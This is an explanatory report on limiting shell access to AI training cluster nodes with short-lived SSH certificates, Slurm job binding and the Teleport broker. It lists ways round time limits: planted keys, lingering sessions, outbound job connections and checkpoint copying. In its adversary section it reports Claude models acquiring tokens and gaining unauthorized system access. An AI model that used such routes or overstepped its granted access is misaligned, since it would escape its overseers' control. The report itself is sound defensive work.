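# Just-in-time, certificate-based and brokered access to AI training cluster nodes

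## Who gets a shell on a training node, and what a time limit can narrow

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of servers that work together on one model. Each server, called a training node, usually has several graphics processors (GPUs). During a run, a node's memory holds part of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Its attached storage may hold checkpoints, the saved copies from which a run restarts after a failure. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest Llama 3 model took 54 days to train on 16,384 GPUs.

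Anyone with a shell (a command line) on a training node may be able to copy the model's weights or alter the training run. Traditionally, people get shells through standing access, which lasts until someone removes it. With just-in-time access, a person instead requests permission for a stated need, and the permission expires automatically after a set time.

### How a person reaches a node

Many training clusters run Slurm, a program that queues work and assigns it to free machines. *Train on SUNK*, a guide from CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU clusters, defines a job as any workload a user submits, from a few seconds on one processor to weeks on thousands of GPUs. Users connect to a login node, which typically has no GPU, and submit jobs from there.

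There are three common ways to get from there to a shell on a training node. The first is SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer. The second is a Slurm job whose only program is a shell. HKUST's guide for its cluster users, *How to Request Interactive Sessions on Compute Nodes*, recommends this for compiling and debugging GPU code because the login nodes lack the hardware for it. The third applies to clusters that run on Kubernetes, a system that manages software in containers, where `kubectl exec` starts a shell inside a running container. CoreWeave offers that command as a way into the login node when SSH is not available, but it works on any container that the user's Kubernetes permissions cover. A time limit on SSH alone therefore does not restrict the other two routes.

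People still need these routes because large runs fail in ways that software cannot always diagnose. Training engineers usually deploy their own jobs and monitor them, largely for problems, according to *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026). Over three months at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues counted 5,506 hangs, in which a job stops making progress without reporting an error. One hang took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. Engineers often start by printing what every process is doing and looking for one that differs from the rest, and *Mycroft* (2025) describes a small profiling tool used for this. Hardware that computes wrong answers without crashing can take longer to diagnose. At Meta, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 37 interruptions from numerical errors in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Engineers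 traced them to seven servers, after investigations that lasted from several hours to multiple days. Automation handled many of the other faults, which is necessary because manual troubleshooting becomes impractical at several thousand GPUs, according to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025). Fewer faults now require a human with a shell, but those that do are unusual, and nobody can predict which commands they will require.

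### The standing account

In the usual arrangement, an engineer generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one on a laptop. An administrator creates a permanent account on the server and adds the public key to a file there, usually called `authorized_keys`. NIST's *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*, a guide from the US standards institute, explains that the server then admits any person or program that holds the private key. Many users can also run `sudo`, which lets them run commands as root, the administrator account.

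On a training cluster, a user tends to have the same account on every node. AWS's *User management on a SageMaker HyperPod Slurm cluster*, the manual for Amazon's managed training clusters, has administrators create each user on every node, with a home directory and SSH keys on storage that all nodes share. On CoreWeave's clusters, administrators put users in one group for standard access and add those who need privileged commands on the login node to a second group for `sudo`. CoreWeave warns that any user with a registered SSH key can log in to any compute node unless the customer adds a restriction.

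The access such a login gives depends on the account. NIST notes that a person using an ordinary account can generally read and change the memory of every process that runs under it, and modify any program it owns. If the training job runs under that account, that memory includes model weights. A person with root access can reach the data of all accounts and install deeply hidden backdoors.

An engineer who changes teams should lose the access that the old role justified. NIST says this too, but someone has to notice the change. CoreWeave has automated part of this. About once a minute, its software compares the cluster's users with the company's directory and deletes the Slurm identity of anyone who has left the directory or the permitted groups. An engineer who changes teams but stays in a permitted group keeps all their access. The comparison also depends on a token, which lasts 364 days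 if it was created in CoreWeave's console. Once the token expires, changes to keys and group membership no longer reach the cluster.

A stolen laptop is more urgent. The thief can use the private key at once unless it is encrypted with a passphrase, which the thief would have to break first. Rhea and Johnson's *Public keys are not enough for SSH security* points out that the laptop probably also holds a list of the servers the engineer has visited. The company must find and delete the matching public key wherever an administrator put it. Rhea and Johnson work for Cloudflare, which sells a replacement for SSH keys, so they have an interest in making the problem sound bad. NIST, which has no product to sell, is also critical. It found that many organizations do not know how many SSH keys they have authorized or who has copies.

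Someone who has been on a server once can also generate a new key pair and add the public half to `authorized_keys`. Organizations often do not audit those files, so the addition can go unnoticed for years, and a login with the new key bypasses the company's system for recording privileged sessions. NIST recommends moving the files to a location where ordinary users cannot write, but a user with `sudo` can still write there.

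One merit of standing keys is that an administrator can inspect a server and see exactly who may enter, which NIST considers very important for audits. SSH certificates (public keys that a trusted authority has signed, with an expiry time) do not allow this kind of inspection.

### Arrangements that replace it

One modest change is to tie the shell to a job. SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, makes an add-on for this, described in the manual *pam_slurm_adopt*. The add-on rejects an SSH login on any node where the user has no running job. It attaches an accepted login to the job and cleans up the login's processes when the job ends. This is a kind of time limit, but a job may run for weeks. Nobody has to approve the shell either, since a user can get one by submitting a job. On the Slurm mailing list, Edmon and Timony (2024), in *Temporarily bypassing pam_slurm_adopt.so*, describe exempting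 chosen groups from the rule. At Timony's site, these are the operations team and the research computing consultants.

With just-in-time access, users must also request permission. Each permission is called a grant, and might allow four hours on sixteen named nodes to investigate a hung run. Anthropic's recommendations on securing frontier models describe a design in which nobody has persistent access to critical production systems, and staff must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business justification.

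Multi-party authorization requires at least one other person to approve a sensitive action or grant of access. Companies often combine it with just-in-time access, but they can use either alone. For example, software can issue four-hour grants without human approval, while an engineer with a permanent account may still need a second person's consent to export model weights. In May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorization among its security measures, alongside egress limits, which cap or block data leaving the cluster network.

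An access broker is a service between the user and the node that checks identity and policy, then issues or holds the credential. Cloudflare (2024) sells one that requires multi-factor authentication, issues short-lived SSH certificates and logs the commands users type.

Cloud providers run their own brokers, including session managers such as AWS Session Manager. A session manager opens the shell through an agent program on the node. The agent connects outward, so the node needs no open SSH port. Cloudflare's tunnel works the same way in the version that Rhea and Johnson describe, with a program on the server that makes outbound connections and carries the user's traffic back over them.

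Every such system also needs a way in when the approval service is down. Break-glass access is an emergency route that skips normal approval, such as a sealed root password for the on-call engineer. The company logs its use and reviews it afterwards. SchedMD's add-on always admits root, even before it reads Slurm's configuration. This provides the emergency route but leaves logging and review to the cluster's owner.

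### Three durations in a four-hour grant

"Four-hour access" can mean several things, which vendors and users tend to conflate. Credential lifetime is how long a certificate or token can open a new session. Session length is how long an opened shell stays usable. A third duration is how long whatever the session leaves behind lasts. A session can outlast the credential that opened it. Rhea and Johnson describe Cloudflare certificates that are valid for two minutes but open connections that can last longer.

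Suppose a company grants an engineer access from 10:00 to 14:00, with a certificate that expires at 14:00, and does nothing else.

| Time | What the engineer does | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Receives the certificate | 14:00 |
| 11:00 | Starts a background process on the node | When someone kills it or the node restarts |
| 11:30 | Adds a new public key to `authorized_keys` on shared storage | When someone finds and deletes it |
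| 12:00 | Copies a checkpoint to a machine outside the cluster | Never |
| 13:50 | Opens a last shell | When the engineer closes it or something cuts it off |

At 14:01 the engineer cannot open another session with the certificate. The shell opened at 13:50 still works, because an SSH server normally checks the certificate only at login. To limit use to four hours, the broker or the server must also close open sessions at 14:00.

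Closing the sessions does not necessarily stop the background process. The job-bound rule would stop it when the job ends, if the login belongs to a job. Neither measure affects files. Replacing the node may not help either, since home directories and SSH keys on a HyperPod cluster's shared file system survive the replacement, according to AWS's *Creating users on a Slurm cluster on SageMaker HyperPod*. If the servers still accept plain keys, the key from 11:30 is in effect a standing credential created using a temporary one.

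A copied checkpoint remains usable after the access used to copy it expires. Checkpoints often run to terabytes, as Wan and colleagues mention, and their size gives some protection, but at one gigabit per second a terabyte can be transferred out in a little over two hours. An egress limit therefore provides protection here that a time limit cannot.

### Four adversaries

How much any of this matters depends on who is trying to get in.

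The simplest adversary is a thief who has only a copied credential, such as a private key taken from an old backup, from a former employee's computer, or by malware that collects keys. If a standing key stays on the servers for a year, the thief has 8,760 hours to use it, compared with at most four hours for the certificate above. Expiry is designed for this case, but it does much less if the thief copied the login token that the engineer uses to obtain certificates, because the thief can then request new ones until the token expires.

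An intruder who already controls an engineer's laptop does not need to steal a credential and use it elsewhere. The intruder can wait until the engineer logs in and then type into the open session, or request access in the engineer's name. Rhea and Johnson mention, as a convenience, that a user whose browser is already logged in just sees a success page when asking for access. An intruder who controls that browser would get the same result. Time limits confine the intruder to the hours when a grant exists or can be obtained. A second approver might stop a false request if the approver checks with the engineer by some route other than the laptop.

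A malicious employee can pass every identity check because the identity is real. The employee usually also has a real reason to request access, such as a hung job, and can carry out the theft in the same session as the repair. A grant limits when the employee can act, and perhaps on which node, and prevents them from acting without a record, but four hours is still ample time for the theft.

The newest of the four is an AI agent running with an employee's permissions. Even an agent that isn't malicious belongs on the list, because it may use access in ways nobody approved. Agents already work close to training. *Plumbline* (2026) describes one that diagnoses failed runs from their records and turns to a human reviewer when it has no hypothesis left that a single job can test. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it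 would have refused to do a year earlier. Security teams don't know about some deployments. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, tells his counterparts elsewhere that at least one of their employees has already connected an agent without saying so. He gives no count, but the claim is plausible.

There is evidence that agents overstep, though none of it comes from a training node. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4.6 aggressively acquired authentication tokens during internal pilot use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards, in an evaluation that was connected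 to the internet through a misconfiguration. Such incidents show that agents can overstep, but they are little evidence of how often one would with an engineer's shell. In any case, an agent that inherits a live grant gets all the access it allows, and can probably do more in four hours than a person typing.

Tampering can also be quicker than theft, because a thief of weights has to move a large amount of data, while a saboteur may need only a moment on one machine. Wan and colleagues explain that nodes constantly combine their results, so a single corrupted gradient (the correction a node computes at each training step) can contaminate the update on every other node. In one accidental case at Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced the problem to 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion. Those values had jumped by more than ten million, which is about as obvious as such an error can be,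 and a deliberate change could be much harder to notice. A saboteur also doesn't always need a shell on a node. ByteDance's engineers restarted jobs 9,582 times in three months to change code or data, and any such change could include a harmful edit.

An adversary's opportunity therefore includes when they can open a session, which nodes and accounts it reaches, how long it stays open, and what remains after it closes. The question is how much, if any, of the opportunity to steal weights or alter a run each of these four adversaries loses compared with standing accounts.

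## Short-lived SSH certificates at AI supercomputing centres

In May 2020, intruders broke into supercomputers across Europe by logging in as researchers. Heavy users get accounts at as many centres as they can, so one compromised account often gave the intruders a way into another centre. Infosecurity Magazine quoted the security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, as saying that an attacker was moving from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials.

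*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives the most detailed first-hand account. Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, whose machine, Balena, had about 400 users. He dates the attack on Balena from 3 May, eight days before a warning about other centres reached Bath. The university took the machine offline on 13 May and reopened it on 22 May. His team believed the intruders had come through other centres where Bath's users had accounts. The team found signs of preparatory work, but no evidence either way on whether the intruders had taken anything.

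ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, closed on 11 May after attackers exploited its login nodes, according to Security Magazine. It reopened ten days later. Intruders got into the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Bavaria by capturing accounts on outside systems where users kept private keys with empty passphrases, then used a software flaw to gain administrator rights, according to the centre, as quoted by the security company Duo. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record that staff at Isambard, a regional machine in south-west England, found no evidence of access but still took it offline and forced users to change their keys.

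The motive is still unclear. EGI's team thought the attackers wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but the University of Edinburgh, which runs ARCHER, denied this for its own incident, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport suspects the mining was camouflage. Nobody reported an attack on AI models, but the same kind of login gives access to training clusters.

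Most centres responded by making the key harder to use on its own. ARCHER replaced every password and key, then required both a passphrase-protected key and a password. Queen Mary University of London also began to require both, citing the 2020 attack. This helps against a thief who has only the key file. The key still doesn't expire, though, and Davenport points out that an administrator who holds a user's public key cannot tell whether the private key has a passphrase or which computer it is on. Those unknowns matter less with an SSH certificate, because the server rejects every copy once the certificate expires.

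### How an SSH certificate works

In a typical system, an engineer gets in through the following steps.

1. The engineer generates a key pair on a laptop, and the private key stays there.
2. A client program sends the public key to the certificate authority (CA) and opens a browser page. There the engineer logs in to an identity provider, the service that checks the organization's passwords and second factors.
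3. The CA receives the engineer's identity from the provider and looks up which accounts that person may use.
4. The CA combines the public key with those account names, an expiry time and any other limits, signs the result with its own private key, and returns it. This is the certificate.
5. The engineer's SSH client presents the certificate to a server and proves that it holds the matching private key.
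6. The server checks the signature against the CA's public key, then checks the dates, the account and the other limits.

Finally, an administrator puts the CA's public key in a file on each server and names that file in the `TrustedUserCAKeys` setting. This setting covers every user, so nobody has to copy individual keys to servers or track them down later. But whoever controls the CA can enter every server that trusts it.

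An administrator can sign a certificate by hand with `ssh-keygen`, which comes with OpenSSH, the usual SSH software on Linux. The following command gives Priya, an invented engineer, access to one account for twelve hours.

```
ssh-keygen -s user_ca -I priya@example.org -z 1042 -n priya.vision \
  -V -5m:+12h -O source-address=203.0.113.0/24 priya.pub
```

| Part of the command | Field in the certificate | Effect |
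|---|---|---|
| `-s user_ca` | Signing CA | Signs with the CA's private key |
| `-I priya@example.org` | Key ID | Appears in the server's log when Priya logs in |
| `-z 1042` | Serial | Gives the certificate a number, which helps in revoking it |
| `-n priya.vision` | Principals | Lists the names that servers match against accounts |
| `-V -5m:+12h` | Valid | Starts five minutes ago, in case clocks disagree, and ends in twelve hours |
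| `-O source-address=...` | Critical options | Makes the server refuse connections from other addresses |
| `priya.pub` | Public key | Identifies the key that the certificate covers |

makandra's *Signed SSH keys/certificates* explains a shorter version of this command and recommends making the validity as short as the task allows. The command `ssh-keygen -L` prints the fields of a finished certificate.

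By default, a principal must match the account name, but a server can keep a file for each account that lists the principals it accepts. A user can also set a single account to trust a CA. CCAT's *Client setup*, a guide from a telescope project, warns that a user who does this without naming a principal lets anyone with a certificate from that CA log in to the account.

A source-address limit blocks a thief who copies the certificate and key to a machine elsewhere, but not an intruder who works from Priya's own laptop. Another option, `force-command`, makes the server run one fixed command whatever the user requests. That suits a script that collects logs every night, but not the open-ended work of diagnosing a hung training run.

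If Priya loses her laptop at noon, the CA's operator can add her certificate to a revocation list, which servers check at login. Without a revocation list, whoever has the laptop could keep logging in until the certificate expires. At CSCS, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, users can revoke a certificate themselves by its serial number. CSCS's *Using SSH* says the revocation takes effect immediately on all its systems.

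### Isambard-AI

The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, a national research machine with 5,448 Nvidia GPUs for training and running large models. Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design*, describe how they designed its access system. Jobs run directly on the hardware for speed, without much of the isolation that virtual machines normally provide, so security depends more on accounts and logins.

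Convenience was also a motive, because many AI researchers are new to supercomputers and expect a web login, according to *Isambard-AI* (2024), by McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods. Most users therefore log in with their own university's credentials through MyAccessID, a European service that links the login systems of many institutions. Vendors and government bodies, including the UK's AI Safety Institute, are outside that federation, so Bristol runs a separate identity provider for them.

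A researcher starts each day by running a program called Clifton on a laptop. Clifton opens the browser login and sends the public key to the CA, a program called Conch that the Bristol team wrote (Favaro-Bedford, 2025, *Conch-quering Federated Cloud SSH!*). An identity broker checks with the project portal that the researcher is allowed access, and Conch then signs a certificate. The certificate lasts 12 hours, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) user guide, *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*. The researcher can now connect to a login node through a jump host, a locked-down server that only forwards SSH connections.

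Each researcher has a separate Linux account for every project. If someone works on a vision project and a speech project, a faulty program running under one account has no automatic access to the other's files. The separation gives less protection if the certificate is stolen because, according to Alam and colleagues, the certificate contains the account names for all of the user's active projects. A thief with a copy of it and the private key could log in to any of those accounts.

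Researchers log in daily, but decisions about who gets access are much less frequent. A staff member creates a project and names its lead researcher, who then invites others. Access ends when the project expires, the lead removes a researcher, or the researcher's university closes their login. The researcher's next certificate request should then fail, and any certificate they already hold expires within 12 hours. This deals well with engineers who leave and keys forgotten on old computers.

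However, nobody reviews the daily request, and the researcher gives no reason for it. Isambard-AI issues short-lived credentials to people whose permission lasts as long as the project, so this isn't just-in-time access. A malicious researcher on the project can log in every morning, just as they could with a permanent account.

The around 20 administrators face stricter rules. They log in with hardware security keys through a separate network and a separate jump host. They take on administrator roles for a limited time, and no role gives root over every service. The design also provides for a kill switch that people outside the Isambard team can operate. It cuts off a suspect user's connection at the jump host, or everyone's if necessary. This ends connections that are already open, which waiting for the certificate to expire would not do.

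The SSH certificate gives a researcher access only to a login node. To get a shell on a training node, the researcher uses Slurm or a web page that starts a Jupyter notebook there without SSH. Web and SSH users authenticate through the same identity broker. But a login node also gives access to shared storage, so a researcher whose project keeps checkpoints there could copy them without entering a training node.

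The published evidence shows that the system works as a login system. Alam and colleagues report a workshop at which 45 trainees ran notebooks simultaneously. They report no penetration test results, and in 2024 they still listed an independent security assessment as a next step.

### How long other centres let a credential last

Most centres issue certificates that last about a day. NERSC, a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre in California, issued certificates before the 2020 attacks. NERSC (2019) set a default lifetime of 24 hours and allowed longer lifetimes for users who obtained authorization. NERSC's *Using sshproxy* gives the same default and states that the centre no longer allows users' old keys, which never expired. NERSC has a practical reason for these limits, as it reports that its most common security incidents are account compromises through stolen credentials.

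CSCS also defaults to one day, but its users can choose one minute. In Finland, CSC requires 24-hour certificates on its machine Roihu. NHR@KIT, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sets a shorter limit without certificates. It keeps users' keys in a central register, and a key for interactive use works for one hour after the last two-factor login.

| Centre | Credential | Lifetime | What the user does for the next one |
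|---|---|---|---|
| BriCS (Isambard-AI) | Certificate | 12 hours | Logs in through a browser |
| NERSC | Certificate | 24 hours by default | Enters a password and a one-time code |
| CSCS | Certificate | One day or one minute | Logs in through a browser |
| CSC (Roihu) | Certificate | 24 hours | Has the key signed again |
| NHR@KIT | Registered key | One hour after login | Enters a one-time code and a password |

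A one-day certificate lifetime is a compromise between security and convenience, since users log in once each morning. A one-minute certificate leaves a thief almost no time to use it, but the user needs a new one for nearly every connection.

Karlsruhe's system also ignores any `authorized_keys` file that users manage, so an intruder who adds a key there cannot log in with it. A centre that adopts certificates has to disable plain keys as well, or a planted key will still work after the certificates expire.

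Daily certificates would have made old keys from captured accounts useless to the intruders of 2020, which is a large gain given what Leibniz found. But the intruders at Balena had about ten days, and an intruder who stays on one machine that long can steal a fresh certificate each morning if users keep their keys there for onward connections. A jump host that only relays traffic avoids this, because the private key never leaves the user's laptop. CSCS documents that method and an older one, in which the user forwards an SSH agent, a program that signs with the user's key, to the jump host. Anyone with root on the jump host could use a forwarded agent for as long as the user stayed connected. Certificates also would not have stopped intruders from using software flaws to gain root from ordinary accounts.

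OPKSSH, an open-source tool, also provides short-lived logins but doesn't need a separate CA. The identity provider's signed login token authenticates the user's public key, and a program on the server checks that token. In *SSH logins in practice*, Birngruber (2026) compared the two approaches for a research campus where hundreds of people log in from computers the campus doesn't manage. Both give short-lived credentials after a web login and need extra software besides the SSH client.

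Birngruber credits OPKSSH with flexible access rules and support for several identity providers. However, it does not verify the server. With certificates, a CA can sign the servers' keys too, so a laptop can verify a server on the first connection without the user having to compare fingerprints. Certificates can also switch off SSH features such as port forwarding, which carries other network traffic through the connection. But somebody has to set up the CA and guard it. OPKSSH has no such CA to attack, though anyone who took over the identity provider could log in under either system.

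### After the certificate expires

CSCS lets scripts log in with certificates that last one minute. CSCS's *Service Accounts* notes that this is enough even for an interactive session, because the session stays open after the certificate expires.

In standard OpenSSH, open sessions continue after the certificate expires, as CSCS describes. The design document for the CCAT telescope project incorrectly states that users are locked out of open sessions at expiry. Some access brokers, however, do close sessions at that point.

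BriCS tries to limit sessions on Isambard-AI in two ways. The shell closes after 24 hours without input, and users may not leave sessions running on login nodes with programs such as tmux, which keep a shell alive after the user disconnects. BriCS explains that such a session would keep an authenticated connection open indefinitely and so bypass the 12-hour limit. This ban explicitly covers attempts by AI agents. It is mostly a policy, because staff have to find a persistent session before they can kill it, though they may do so without warning.

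The 24-hour timeout is also longer than the certificate's lifetime. Suppose Priya gets a certificate at 09:00 and logs in at 20:59, a minute before it expires. Her shell can sit idle until 20:59 the next day, almost 36 hours after the CA issued the certificate. If she types something before then, the 24 hours start again.

Batch jobs last longer still. BriCS tells users to submit long work to Slurm, and a job that Priya submits at 20:59 runs with her account's access to files long after her certificate has expired. The job could submit another job before it ends. If the network allows outbound connections, the job could also connect to an outside computer and give whoever controls that computer a shell on the cluster without an SSH login. Centres need long jobs, so they cannot end each job when its user's certificate expires. They have to limit what jobs can reach over the network and monitor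 what they do.

### Shells that end with a job

Slurm's add-on `pam_slurm_adopt` deals with part of this problem by admitting users only to nodes where they have a running job. The add-on is a login check run by PAM, the part of Linux that applies an administrator's chosen checks when a user logs in. It "adopts" an accepted login by placing it in the group of processes that Slurm tracks for the job.

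Every program the user then starts joins the same group, including programs detached from the shell. When the job ends, Slurm kills the whole group. A tmux session that would survive logout on a login node therefore ends with the job on a compute node. SchedMD recommends disabling `pam_systemd`, another standard login module, because it can move the login into a different group, where Slurm would not find it.

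The limit depends on how long the job runs. At Bath, Balena's rules capped jobs at one week. Training the largest Llama 3 model took at least 54 days, as long as 108 consecutive 12-hour certificates. If such a run were a single Slurm job, a shell opened on the first day could stay open until the last. Large runs fail often, but engineers may restart the training program inside the same Slurm job, in which case Slurm leaves the shell open.

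A long training run usually occupies whole nodes, so a colleague who wants to help with a fault cannot get in by starting a job there. The company can exempt the colleague from the rule, or run the training under a shared account that several engineers may use. A shared account normally makes it hard to tell who did what, but with certificates the server's log records the key ID at login, which can identify the person.

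Combining the two controls is still worthwhile. A thief with a copied certificate would need an account with a job on the target node, and an engineer whose job has ended could not use a still-valid certificate to return to it. However, neither control checks whether the engineer needs a shell.

### When certificates renew themselves

The CCAT telescope project, whose data centre is at the University of Cologne, doesn't train large models, but it explains the reasons for each of its choices in more detail than the AI centres do. It gives people certificates that last 16 hours, long enough for a working day across time zones, and only members of one GitHub team can get them.

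According to CCAT's *SSH Access for Operators*, "the certificate renews itself" after a setup that takes about five minutes. A small program runs before each SSH connection and checks whether the certificate has expired. If it has, the program opens a browser page for a GitHub login, which takes about three seconds. CCAT's software then checks that the person is still in the team, the CA signs a new certificate, and the connection goes ahead. No one else is involved, and the user does not have to give a reason.

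An engineer who belongs to the team for three years therefore has three years of access, through a series of 16-hour certificates. These still have advantages over a permanent key, because someone CCAT removes from the team cannot get another certificate, and a key from an old backup is useless once its certificate has expired. CCAT relies on this expiry when it leaves private keys unencrypted on users' disks, arguing that the GitHub login is the real barrier. The argument holds against a thief who finds the files a week later, but not against an intruder who controls the laptop and so has the key, the renewal program and probably a browser already logged in to GitHub.

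Short-lived certificates also cut off former members only if the list of authorized users is current. In an earlier version of CCAT's system, administrators assigned each user a role by hand and had to remember to remove it when someone left the GitHub team. If they forgot, the CA could have kept issuing 16-hour certificates to the former member. CCAT replaced that software with a program that checks GitHub team membership at each login.

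CCAT also removes the human login for automated services. A service receives a 24-hour certificate, and a timer tries to renew it every six hours. The service proves its identity with the key of its current certificate, so it needs no password after the first day. A thief who stole both the certificate and its key could presumably renew the certificate before it expired, as the service does, so CCAT's claim that a stolen certificate is valid for at most 24 hours holds only for the certificate itself. CCAT uses this danger as an argument against 30-day certificates, but it applies to 24-hour ones too. The obstacle to such a thief is a rule that limits access to the CA to addresses on the university's network and any others that CCAT adds.

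CSCS's one-minute certificates have the same weakness, but it lies in the API key used to obtain them. A script presents this key, a long secret, each time it requests a certificate, and no person is involved. A copied certificate works for only a minute, but a thief who copies the API key can request new certificates until somebody replaces the key.

CCAT also deliberately gives its two or three senior administrators standing access with full root privileges, using permanent keys on hardware tokens, so they can log in when GitHub or the CA is down. The token never releases its key and needs a touch for each login, so a thief would have to steal the token itself.

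The certificate format allows a stricter system. The CA could refuse to sign until the engineer names a fault and a colleague approves, then issue a four-hour certificate that only the affected nodes accept. Among these centres, NERSC comes closest to this for ordinary users by requiring authorization for longer-lived certificates, but its standard daily certificate needs only a login.

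## Teleport: a broker between engineers and nodes

Teleport, an access broker from a company of the same name, can add the step that most of those centres leave out. Its certificate authority can withhold access to a training node until the engineer gives a reason and colleagues approve. The company markets it for GPU clusters, and Teleport's *Unified Identity for AI Compute Infrastructure* claims that an engineer's access to GPU nodes "expires automatically when the task closes". The only testimonial on that page comes from a stock exchange, so it is little evidence of how AI companies use the product. The technical documentation is more informative and shows that several of the most useful protections are off by default.

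### From login to shell

Suppose a training run hangs and Priya, the hypothetical engineer, needs a shell on node gpu-0417. Teleport's documentation describes roughly the following steps for getting one.

1. Priya runs `tsh login` on her laptop. This contacts the Proxy Service, usually the only part of Teleport that faces the public internet, and she logs in through the company's identity provider.
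2. The Auth Service, which is Teleport's CA, signs a certificate that lists her roles. A role is a named set of permissions.
3. Her usual roles do not cover gpu-0417, so she files an access request. Once enough reviewers approve, she can get a certificate that includes the extra role.
4. She runs `tsh ssh`. The node has already opened an outbound connection to the Proxy, and the Proxy passes her traffic along it.
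5. The node agent, a Teleport program on gpu-0417, checks the certificate's signature and her roles, then opens the shell.
6. The node agent records the session and sends the recording and a series of audit events to the Auth Service.

Each component holds different keys, so the damage from a break-in depends on where it happens.

| Component | What it holds | What an intruder there could do |
|---|---|---|
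| Priya's laptop | Her private key and certificate | Use her access until the certificate expires |
| Identity provider | The power to vouch for employees | Log in as any of them |
| Auth Service | The CA's private keys | Create access to every node |
| Proxy Service | Certificates of people who log in through a browser | Use those people's access |
| Node agent | The node's own certificate and key | Impersonate that node |

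The Auth Service needs the most protection. According to Teleport's *API Architecture*, a company can have a hardware security module manage the CA's keys. The module signs certificates without releasing the key, so the key can't be copied, but an intruder who controls the Auth Service could presumably still use it to sign certificates. Administrators with a shell on the Auth Service's machine can also sign certificates there as a super-admin, and Teleport's *MFA for Administrative Actions* explains that these certificates skip the multi-factor checks that can otherwise apply to administrative work.

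In the cloud edition, Teleport runs the Auth Service on its own infrastructure, so an outside supplier holds the keys to every training node. An AI company that finds this unacceptable can host the service itself, but it would still depend on Teleport's code, in which a serious login flaw was found in 2025.

### What an access request contains

By default, users cannot request extra access. An administrator has to write a role that defines what they may request and on what terms. The policy below lets training engineers request a shell on gpu-0417 for up to four hours, and two people must approve each request. It follows the format in Teleport's *Configure Access Requests*.

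```
kind: role
version: v7
metadata:
  name: training-engineer
spec:
  allow:
    request:
      roles: ['gpu-0417-shell']
      max_duration: 4h
      reason:
        mode: required
      thresholds:
        - approve: 2
          deny: 1
---
kind: role
version: v7
metadata:
  name: gpu-0417-shell
spec:
  allow:
    logins: ['train-debug']
    node_labels:
      name: gpu-0417
  options:
    max_session_ttl: 4h
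```

The first role goes to every training engineer. The second gives access to the account `train-debug` on one node, and nobody holds it permanently. A third role must specify who can review requests for the second. Teleport includes just-in-time requests only in its paid Enterprise edition.

Since a separate role for every node would be impractical on a large cluster, administrators can write one role for all training nodes and let engineers request individual nodes from it. Reviewers see only the requested node's ID, a long string of characters, unless a further setting lets them look up the node. Without that setting, they cannot tell which node the request is for or check it against the fault described in the stated reason.

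Reasons are optional by default. When the policy requires one, any text will do, though an administrator can make the approval rules depend on the text. One of Teleport's examples normally requires three approvals, but one approval is enough if the reason starts with "Ticket" and a number and the reviewer also gives a reason. The rule doesn't check whether the ticket exists.

A two-person rule like the one above can weaken by accident, because a policy can list several thresholds and a request has to meet only one of them. If someone adds a second threshold that requires only one administrator's approval, an administrator can approve a request alone. Anyone who can edit roles could also change the 2 to a 1, so changes to the policy need a second person's approval too.

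The four-hour limit appears twice because Teleport limits the approval and the certificate separately. `max_duration` sets how long Priya can use the approval, up to 14 days. `max_session_ttl` sets how long each certificate can last. A certificate also cannot outlast her current login. Suppose she logs in at 09:00 for 12 hours and gets her approval at 19:00. Her new certificate ends with her login at 21:00, but she can log in again and use the approval until 23:00. With a `max_duration` of four days, as in one of Teleport's examples, she could log in again every morning and use the same approval without asking anyone again.

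GitLab, a software company, uses Teleport for its production systems. In GitLab's *Teleport Approver Workflow*, approved requests last 12 hours, during which the engineer can open several sessions. Engineers can renew a request before or after it expires, but must go through the same approval process.

A pending request expires after an hour by default. If a run hangs at 03:00, the approvers may well be asleep. On a run with 16,384 GPUs, the number used for the largest Llama 3 model, a two-hour wait would waste nearly 33,000 GPU-hours.

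Teleport can automatically approve access requests from staff who are on call. Teleport's *Run the PagerDuty Access Request Plugin* describes how to connect Teleport to PagerDuty, a service that manages on-call rotas. The plugin approves a request if the requester is on the rota for a chosen service. Teleport has similar plugins for Opsgenie and ServiceNow.

Automatic approval for on-call engineers keeps the time limit and the record but removes the human check. An intruder who controls the on-call engineer's laptop can get access without deceiving anyone, and an employee who can edit the rota may be able to approve their own access. The rota therefore needs as much protection as the list of reviewers.

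Administrators can also write rules that automatically approve requests based on team, role or type of node, according to Teleport. If a rule approves everything the training team requests, its members effectively have standing permission, though each use is recorded. Keeping the threshold at two approvals might be safer, because the rule works by submitting a review and one person would presumably still have to approve the request.

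### Controls on an open session

| Control | Default | Effect when on |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnection at certificate expiry | Off | Closes open sessions when the certificate expires |
| Idle timeout | None | Closes a session after a set time without activity |
| Per-session multi-factor check | Off | Asks the user to authenticate again for each new session |
| Session recording | On, at the node | Saves what the terminal displayed |
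| Kernel-level recording | Off | Logs commands, network connections and, if selected, opened files |
| Moderated session | Off | Keeps the session from starting until another person joins |

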